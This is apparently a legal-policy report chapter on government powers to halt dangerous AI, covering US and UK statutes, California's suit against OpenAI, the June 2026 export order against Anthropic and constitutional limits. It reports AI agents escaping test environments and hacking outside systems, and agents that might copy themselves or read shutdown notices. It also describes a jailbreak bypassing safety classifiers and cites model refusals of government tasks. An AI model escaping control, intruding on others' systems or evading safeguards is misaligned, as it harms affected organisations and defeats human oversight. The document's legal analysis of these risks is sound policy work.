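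Anti-hacking law is poorly suited to loss of control because prosecutors would have to prove that a person intended the intrusion. Nothing in the published accounts of the Hugging Face attack suggests that anyone at OpenAI did. Carelessness in running a test does not amount to hacking, though it may be grounds for a civil suit.

Search warrants are more promising than prosecutions because investigators do not need to know who is guilty. They need only convince a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime, and an intrusion by an unknown attacker usually looks like a crime. Since 2016, federal rules have also let a single judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers across the country. Without first asking the owners, the FBI used such a warrant in April 2021 to delete malicious programs that hackers had left on hundreds of American email servers.

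That operation is probably the closest precedent for removing copies of an escaped model from other people's machines. But the FBI knew the programs' names and locations, and the programs did not move. An AI system might copy itself elsewhere during the search or run on computers rented through an apparently normal account. An American warrant also gives the FBI no authority over servers in another country.

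### California's suit against OpenAI

A government can also ask an ordinary court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. It must persuade a judge that the defendant is breaking the law, or is about to. A judge can issue an urgent temporary order within days, but the government usually has to show that it will probably win the case and that waiting would do more harm than the order. The judge can fit the order to the problem, for example by banning one kind of test until the developer has secured its computers.

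California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court in November, seeking an injunction. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later. According to International Business Times UK, the suit makes two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems. The second is that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people, and that its danger outweighs its social value.

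Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI end the nuisance and give up any profits it made through unlawful conduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the company would have to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments. Bonta also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of the 80 alleged losses of control as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. It could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements individually. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson that were calculated that way.

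An injunction has to address future harm, so the most important allegation may concern an incident after the Hugging Face attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes an alleged escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. According to the complaint, an agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. If this is true, it undermines any argument that OpenAI has already fixed the problem and needs no court order.

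According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. OpenAI probably cannot blame the agents, because California bars that defence. Both claims were undecided as of mid-November. The nuisance claim is the less certain of the two, since much of the harm it describes has not happened.

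Public nuisance is becoming a common basis for suing AI companies. The Florida Attorney General asked a court to end what he called a dangerous public nuisance created by ChatGPT. An advantage of this approach is that the government must prove its case in public before it gets a final order. But a judge can only give orders to someone the government can identify and bring to court.

### Two British statutes

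The United Kingdom's emergency powers are broader than any of the American ones but expire sooner. Under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the King makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice, and a senior minister can make them alone if going through the King would cause serious delay. The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption to supplies of money, energy or food, so an AI system's attack on banks or the power grid could qualify whether or not a human directed it.

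The emergency must have begun or be about to begin. The need for regulations must be urgent, and existing law must be too slow or possibly too weak to deal with the emergency. Ministers can then ban activities and requisition or destroy property, with or without compensation, if the measures are proportionate. They could order a British data centre to switch off its machines and erase a model. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them, and they lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones.

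These conditions make the act a last resort. The government did not use it even for COVID-19, because it already had public health laws and had time to pass a new one. The act would also not help against a model that was still in training and might become dangerous in a year, or one running on a server abroad, such as in Virginia.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 deals more narrowly with the transfer of sensitive companies and technology. A minister can examine a deal if they reasonably suspect it may endanger national security. To block the deal or impose final conditions, the minister must find that it more likely than not poses a risk to national security, and must consider the order necessary and proportionate. The full assessment can take 75 working days, but the minister can freeze the deal in the meantime with an interim order. The act covers algorithms and software as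 well as companies, and buyers must notify the government before taking a stake of more than 25% in many British AI businesses.

In July 2022 the government used the act to stop a Beijing company from licensing vision-sensing technology developed at the University of Manchester. The government could also use it to stop a rival state from buying a British developer or acquiring its model. But the power applies only when somebody gains control of a company or an asset, so it would not cover a British developer that trained a dangerous model itself and kept it.

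### Whether existing law is enough

The usefulness of these laws depends heavily on where the danger comes from.

| Law | A domestic developer loses control of its system | A foreign company's model is the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Demands for information; a halt is doubtful | Orders to American suppliers only |
| IEEPA | Unavailable without a substantial foreign source | Frozen assets and bans on dealings |
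| Communications Act | Radio in a national emergency; cables only in war or under threat of war | The same, for links on American soil |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Warrants to search and delete; convictions need human intent | Warrants for American computers only |
| State-court injunction | Detailed orders to a known developer | Hard to enforce if the company has no local presence |
| Civil Contingencies Act (UK) | Almost any urgent measure, for 30 days at a time | Measures inside the UK only |
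| National Security and Investment Act (UK) | Nothing, unless control changes hands | Blocks on buying British companies or technology |

The case for relying on existing law is that legislatures wrote emergency statutes broadly because they could not foresee every emergency. Courts can also act quickly, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic needed no new legislation. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, accept that emergency powers might let the government restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency, but argue that a standing system of government approval for new models would need an act of Congress because of the major questions doctrine. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) predicts that courts would immediately block mandatory licensing without a plausible basis in statute.

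Others think presidents have already stretched the old laws too far. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat with very different views on regulation, said Congress had not passed the DPA to let officials "extort American companies" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026).

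Existing law is probably enough for a short intervention against a known company, especially a foreign one. The worst gap is in the United States, where no general statute clearly lets the federal government halt an American system that has escaped by accident in peacetime. Without such a statute, officials may resort to threats. Rozenshtein notes that a company that doubts a Defense Production Act order is lawful would probably have to obey it while asking a court to suspend it, because disobedience is a crime. Many companies would give in before an order arrived, in which case no court would decide whether the government had the power it threatened to use.

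## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

In June 2026 the US government went beyond threats and issued an order against Anthropic. The Commerce Department based the order on export controls, which are rules that require a government licence to send goods, software or technology abroad or release them to foreigners. Until then, export controls had affected AI mainly through restrictions on chips. The department lifted the order before any court ruled on it, so its legality remains unsettled.

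### From the executive order to the return of the models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework for frontier models. Under the framework, a developer could show the government a model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on "trusted partners" who would get it first. Under section 3(c), that part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

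A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Perez explains that it was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. The safety of the public release therefore depended heavily on Fable 5's classifiers, programs that detected requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and sent them to a weaker model.

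A researcher at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way past them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the report to officials, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). An unnamed official cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

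At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The commerce department uses such letters to tell a single company that it now needs an export licence for a named item. They take effect immediately, without public consultation, and the department had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg obtained a copy. Its report, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), quotes the letter's central demand that Anthropic obtain a licence to provide either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Anthropic faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed.

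The demand covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including American customers, whom Lutnick had not told it to cut off.

Access returned in stages after daily talks. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but he left Fable 5 restricted. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his statement that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass, and the company restored Fable 5 worldwide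 on 1 July.

### The dispute over the facts

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary, so the government's case has to come from what officials and their allies said elsewhere. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports the account of David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model.

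Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the Commerce Department. He told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models.

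Anthropic gave its side on the evening of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described the bypass as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. Before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic suspected that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

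The two sides were partly answering different questions. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling it because it has a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's comparison with other models matters a great deal under the first approach but hardly at all under the second. A serious argument for the second is that a government cannot take back an ability once it has spread. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that officials could call dangerous, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict models with comparable hacking skills. A large lead over its competitors would explain why officials singled out Mythos 5, but they have not shown that it had one.

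Nationality was also an odd test for this danger. Under the letter, an American criminal could have kept exploiting the flaw in Fable 5, but a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could not have used the model to help repair it. Lutnick based his demand on nationality because export law is about foreigners and gives the department no general power to recall a defective product.

### Section 4817 and the missing identification

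For the first few days, lawyers had to guess at the order's legal basis. On 15 June, Rozenshtein and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* both thought the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely source, but noted that the government had not said so. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Lutnick had cited two provisions in it. Perez still called the legal basis unstated in October, but accounts that draw on the letter itself are more reliable on this point.

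The first is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 act. It directs the commerce secretary to control exports of emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. *Title 50—War and National Defense* helps the government in one respect, because it expressly allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which is what an is-informed letter does.

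But the power covers only technology that the government has identified through a procedure set out in the same section. The president must lead a process that includes the departments of Defense, Energy and State. Participants must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, whether controls would keep it from spreading, and how controls would affect American development, and they must allow a period for public comment. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days when the order was issued. The Commerce Department could cite its 2018 request for comments on a list of candidate technologies that included AI, but listing a technology as a candidate does not identify it for control.

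Kessler told the committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He explained that other departments review licence applications but need not sign off on is-informed letters. He may be right, but that leaves open whether anyone had ever identified the technology in the letter. Two Democratic and two Republican House members had asked about this on 18 June, when they put twelve questions to Lutnick in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

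The worldwide order is also hard to reconcile with two other limits in section 4817. In setting the level of control, the secretary must consider the technology's likely users and uses, and which countries already face restrictions. The secretary also may not control anything covered by the exceptions in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, including the one for informational materials that helped TikTok in 2020. The Harvard Law Review essay treats that exception as a limit found in sanctions law but not in export regulations, although section 4817 applies it to controls imposed under that section. No court has decided whether a model or its answers count as informational materials.

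### Whether a model is technology

In export law, "technology" means information, such as a jet engine blueprint, that is needed to develop, produce or use an item. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) observes that Lutnick's letter did not identify any item that the two Claude models were needed to develop, produce or use. The regulations' definition does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and cannot have referred to systems like Claude.

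A model's weights fit the definition best. Rozenshtein regards them as the technology itself, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. The Biden administration put the weights of advanced models on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. Controlling weights would also have done little about the reported danger. The weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Claude, so the control would have affected few people other than Anthropic's foreign staff.

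The government could argue instead that some of a model's answers are technology. Working code for a cyberattack might be information needed to develop a controlled hacking tool, and Rozenshtein thinks the definition arguably covers it. A redrafted contract or a meeting summary would not qualify. To justify banning the whole model on this theory, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not keep the dangerous answers from foreign users, a factual point the two sides disputed. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the letter restricted the models by name and did not mention particular answers.

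### Whether remote use is an export

BIS had told companies for years that letting a foreigner use a computer over the internet does not count as exporting it. In an advisory opinion on cloud computing, in which customers run programs on a provider's machines, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that the service itself fell outside the export regulations because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask its customers' nationality. In 2026, Anthropic had to shut off all its customers because it could not tell which of them were foreign.

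In a second opinion, in 2011, BIS did not require a licence for foreign IT workers on a cloud provider's own staff who maintained the service, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013).

The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), is the closest to Claude's case. It concerned customers who use an application in the cloud without downloading it. BIS again found no export of software, but added that "there may be export of technology in this context" without explaining when. That clause gives the government its best argument, because an answer from Claude could convey controlled know-how even though the program stays in the United States. BIS also confined its 2009 opinion to the facts before it, which did not include a system that could write an attack on request.

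For foreigners inside the United States, the government has to rely on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to them as an export to their home country. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that chatting with Claude releases neither, because users see only its answers, not its weights, design or code. BIS itself explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology was not a release.

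The government might respond that a user can extract a model's abilities through its answers. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's replies to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this to Claude. The essay's counterargument is that export rules for ordinary software exclude object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from it with enough work. The comparison with software is persuasive for ordinary users, but less so for a laboratory that sends millions of questions. A limit on bulk querying would have had a stronger legal basis than a ban on every foreign user.

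In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of restricted American technology. Rozenshtein and the Mayer Brown lawyers take the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have this power. The bill is only modest evidence of that, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have. The three advisory opinions are stronger evidence, because companies relied on them and BIS still had them on its website when it took the opposite position.

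### A worldwide rule in a provision about military intelligence

Lutnick's second ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules made under the 2018 act. The text is in *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It allows BIS to require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, or support particular military uses by those services. The countries include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. The listed organisations include Russia's GRU and the intelligence bureau of China's Joint Staff Department.

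Looking beyond those countries is arguably reasonable, because a GRU officer could open an account from Toronto under a false name and Anthropic had no reliable way to detect this. The provision covers diversion as well as direct sales and applies to the listed services wherever they operate. The Mayer Brown analysis on Mondaq accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis.

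The wording still fits the order badly. A power to restrict specific exports is an unlikely basis for banning all of them, including exports to allied governments and to researchers inside Anthropic's own offices. Mayer Brown's lawyers found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner regardless of country or purpose. BIS also reviews licence applications under this section with a presumption of denial, which makes sense for a hostile intelligence service such as the GRU but not for a customer in a friendly country, such as a British bank.

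The government's case is therefore strongest for keeping the weights from foreign intelligence services and weakest for cutting off ordinary users in friendly countries. The department had a less contentious option. As the Mayer Brown analysis suggests, BIS could have identified the technical features that worried it and listed them under 0Y521, a temporary category of the control list. Developers would then have known what BIS feared, and the rule would have applied to all of them. But such a rule would have taken longer to prepare, and officials believed the danger was immediate.

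### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The San Jose company, which makes software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5. Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and that no existing control covered models hosted in the cloud. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek a temporary block in the meantime. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because competitors would keep advancing while its developers waited.

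The models came back online before the court could rule. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. The case therefore set no precedent, and the department could send another similar letter.

HSF Kramer concludes that companies may get a faster and better result by cooperating with regulators than by suing them. That is probably good advice for a company losing sales every day. But if every developer follows it, the government can keep using a doubtful power without having to defend it.

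### GPT-5.6 and the claim of a licensing system

Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reported that Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, worried the government could do the same to another company, "like OpenAI". Within days OpenAI was in a similar position, though without a formal order. It had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it was limiting the release at the government's request. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company did not believe that such a process "should become the long-term default".

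The administration approved a broad launch about two weeks later. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argued that this approval completed a pattern in which the government decided what standards a model had to meet, who could have it early and when the public could use it, without a statute giving it that power. The centre is a progressive organisation that often criticises President Trump, but his opponents are not alone in this view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also described the June executive order as creating an involuntary approval system in practice.

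The framework is still legally voluntary, because Executive Order 14409 does not make it illegal to release a product without permission, as a licensing system would. Just Security points out that the order does not invoke any statute that could support a permit requirement. Section 3(c) gives developers only limited protection, however. It prevents anyone from reading a licensing power into that section, but leaves the Commerce Department's powers under other laws untouched. The letter to Anthropic therefore did not breach the order.

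The evidence that the government compelled the company is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI. By the administration's own account, it asked Anthropic to pause, Anthropic refused, and the export order followed. OpenAI agreed to wait, and Perez traces the government's influence over it to voluntary testing agreements from 2024. But OpenAI had just seen the order take two of its main competitor's models offline. Kessler made the connection in July, when he told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

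Two cases in one month show that a leading American developer would take a serious risk by refusing a request to delay. They do not prove that every new model needs approval, and both came before the government finished the framework in August. The claim that this is a licensing system is accurate about the pressure on developers but makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it is. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, learn why an official refused, and appeal. Because the framework is unpublished, the public cannot tell what a developer must show before release or how long officials may take to answer.

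## Constitutional and human-rights limits on intervention

Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 order without suing, but it had already sued over the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk. Two federal courts reached opposite results on nearly the same facts, so their rulings are a good guide to how judges may treat future interventions.

A judge reviewing an intervention usually starts with the statute officials cite as authority for it. The judge interprets its wording and checks that officials followed the required procedure and gave reasons that the evidence supports. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts set aside decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious", for instance because officials ignored an important part of the problem. An order that passes these tests can still violate the Constitution.

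Congress sometimes limits this review. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's review provisions, which would make an order like the one of June 2026 harder to challenge. But even under broad limits on review, courts can still hear constitutional claims unless Congress clearly intends to exclude them, as Lawfare explains, citing the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Webster v. Doe*.

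### What the president may do without Congress

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had rejected such a power five years earlier. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the seizure was unlawful. Judges now rely mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential acts into three categories according to what Congress has done.

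The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, as with an order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act against a dangerous foreign developer. A challenger would have to argue that the order violated somebody's rights or that the federal government as a whole lacked the power to issue it.

When Congress has been silent, Justice Jackson wrote, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" where the extent of presidential power depends on events. An order to halt an American system that had escaped by accident in peacetime would probably fall into this zone. The president's best precedent is the *Prize Cases* (1863), in which the Supreme Court upheld the blockade Abraham Lincoln ordered against an armed rebellion before Congress had approved it. A president might be justified in acting that quickly if the system was shutting down power stations, but not if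 it had only produced a worrying test result.

Presidential power is weakest when the president defies Congress. Justice Jackson put President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in this category. Closing fibre-optic cables in peacetime would probably belong there too, given the limits in the Communications Act.

The AI Kill Switch Act could change which category a shutdown order falls into. A pending bill is weak evidence of what Congress wants. If Congress voted the power down, a president who used it anyway would be in much the same position as Truman. If Congress passed the bill, a president who ignored its conditions would also leave the order vulnerable to legal challenge.

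Anthropic relied on *Youngstown* when it challenged President Trump's instruction that every federal agency stop using its products. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that claim, although Anthropic won most of the case. Judge Rita Lin found that the company had mentioned procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. Her reasoning would not help a president much in a shutdown case, because deciding what the government buys is very different from stopping a company from serving everyone else.

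### Whether a shutdown restricts speech

The argument that computer code is speech comes largely from a dispute over encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but the State Department required an export licence. A federal district court held in 1996 that source code, the text that programmers write, was protected speech. It found the licensing scheme an unconstitutional prior restraint, a restriction imposed before anybody has spoken. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 but limited its ruling to source code used to express scientific ideas. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the Supreme Court never decided the question.

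Later courts gave more weight to what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs and not any idea the code expressed.

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They also expect it to protect text that people create with a model, but not to give the model speech rights of its own.

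A developer's best argument therefore rests on the rights of the people who read a model's answers. The First Amendment protects a right to receive information even when the sender has no rights under it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office deliver communist propaganda from abroad only if the addressee asked for it. Shutting down a popular chatbot would cut millions of people off from information and from a tool that many of them use to write.

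The government can answer a First Amendment challenge by arguing that it is acting against conduct. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed New York to close a bookshop used for prostitution, although the closure stopped the sale of books. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers is likewise engaging in conduct rather than expressing an opinion. In January 2025, the Court also upheld a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied but found that the government's concern about the collection of Americans' data justified the law.

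The conduct argument is convincing for an escaped agent but much weaker if officials object to a chatbot's political answers. An order against publishing AI research would face the strictest test. Mark and Scher explain that the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. In 1979, a judge did block a magazine article about hydrogen bomb design, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

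Licensing the release of models might be easier to defend. Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow it as an administrative restraint with procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision by the censor and prompt review by a judge.

### A hearing before or after the order

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking life, liberty or property without due process of law. Officials must normally give notice and hear objections before making a final decision. To decide how much process is due, courts weigh what the person could lose, the risk of a mistake, the value of extra safeguards, and the burden those safeguards would place on the government.

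Urgency is the government's best reason for acting before giving notice or a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago destroy food without a prior hearing when inspectors considered it rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. Courts also let the government freeze a suspected terrorist group's assets without warning, since a warning would give the group time to move them. An AI system might copy itself during a notice period, and AI agents with access to a developer's internal messages might read the notice.

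The developer can reply that officials are most likely to make mistakes about technology that only the developer understands well. A hearing may also take very little time. In August 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, which the Pentagon had put on a public list of Chinese military companies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the ruling requires officials to disclose their unclassified evidence and allow at least a written reply before they apply such a label, unless they can show a particular need for urgency.

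These arguments support a brief halt followed by a hearing, but not deleting a model before its owner can respond. A foreign developer with no property or presence in the United States generally cannot claim due process.

### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment also requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. If the government seized a company's data centre and ran it, it would almost certainly owe the company money. The Supreme Court made the government pay for some of the losses of a coal mine it had seized and operated during a wartime labour dispute in 1943.

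An order to stop work is different because the government doesn't take possession of anything. In 1942 the government closed gold mines so that miners would move to work more useful to the war. The Supreme Court denied the owners compensation in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). A short pause in running a model would probably be even harder to treat as a taking.

A developer would have a better claim to compensation if the government deleted its model, which could be worth billions of dollars. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Supreme Court held that the duty to compensate covers personal property as well as land. It has also treated trade secrets as property, so the government might have to compensate a developer for forcing it to disclose its model's weights.

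In response, the government could cite *United States v. Caltex* (1952). The US Army had destroyed oil depots in Manila to keep them from approaching Japanese forces, and the Supreme Court held that the owners were not entitled to compensation. Courts have likewise allowed states to destroy property that endangers others, such as diseased trees. These precedents would help the government less if officials could have secured the model instead of deleting it. Even a successful claim usually brings money rather than the return of the property, so the takings clause affects the cost of an intervention more than its legality.

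### One dispute, two rulings

The dispute over Anthropic's usage limits, which had led Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to threaten the company with the Defense Production Act, became a public break on 27 February 2026. President Trump posted his instruction to federal agencies on social media and called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also barred every military contractor from doing any business with it. On 4 March Anthropic received formal notices under two statutes, and five days later it challenged them in separate courts.

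The California case concerned section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers from sensitive systems. The section defines the danger as a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. On 27 August, Judge Lin held that this meant covert sabotage, and that a company that openly insisted on contract terms did not become an adversary by being difficult or criticising the government.

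The D.C. Circuit case concerned section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing. The section covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that Anthropic wanted the court to read "manipulate" as requiring malice, as the surrounding words do. On 25 September the court rejected this reading by two votes to one. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took the phrase to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which made Anthropic's motives irrelevant.

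On that definition, training a model to refuse certain tasks can count as manipulation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage", as MeriTalk reports. The majority pointed to tasks that Claude had refused for government users. Judge Lin had considered one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The judge found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem.

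The two courts also differed over how much the Pentagon's procedural mistakes mattered. Section 3252 required Hegseth to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his letters named none. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. The government argued that these errors were harmless. Judge Lin disagreed, because an error is harmless only if it clearly did not affect the procedure or the result, and Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information.

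Section 4713 separately requires notice and a chance to respond. Mondaq reports that the Pentagon did not meet these requirements before the designation, but that the D.C. Circuit found the failure harmless. The majority reasoned that an earlier response would not have changed Hegseth's decision, since Anthropic's later response did not change it. This approach rewards officials for having made up their minds, because the more firmly they have decided, the easier it is to call a missing hearing harmless.

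An earlier hearing might have exposed a serious factual error. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat. According to undisputed evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on Pentagon systems. The government dropped the claim and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon tested each new version and decided when to install it. The D.C. Circuit thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates.

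The courts disagreed about whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The different statutes cannot explain this disagreement, since the same First Amendment applied in both cases. Judge Lin found unlawful retaliation. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told the company that they were "very close" to a deal. The D.C. Circuit majority saw "no causal connection" between Anthropic's speech and the designation, and attributed the designation to the company's refusal of a contract term.

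Michael's memorandum partly supports both views, because it lists the contract terms as well as the public criticism. The courts also reviewed different acts. The California case included the president's post and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and the government conceded that no statute authorised the ban. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that, before the D.C. Circuit ruled, the government stressed that the two designations were separate. Even so, Judge Lin's account fits the timing better, because the Pentagon had accepted similar usage limits for about two years without recording any supply-chain concern.

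Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's decision. She thought Congress wrote the 2018 law to address threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she warned, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer gives the example of a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without enough protection. Section 4713 governs purchasing, so the government cannot use it to shut down a model, but the ruling gives the government considerable leverage over developers that want its business.

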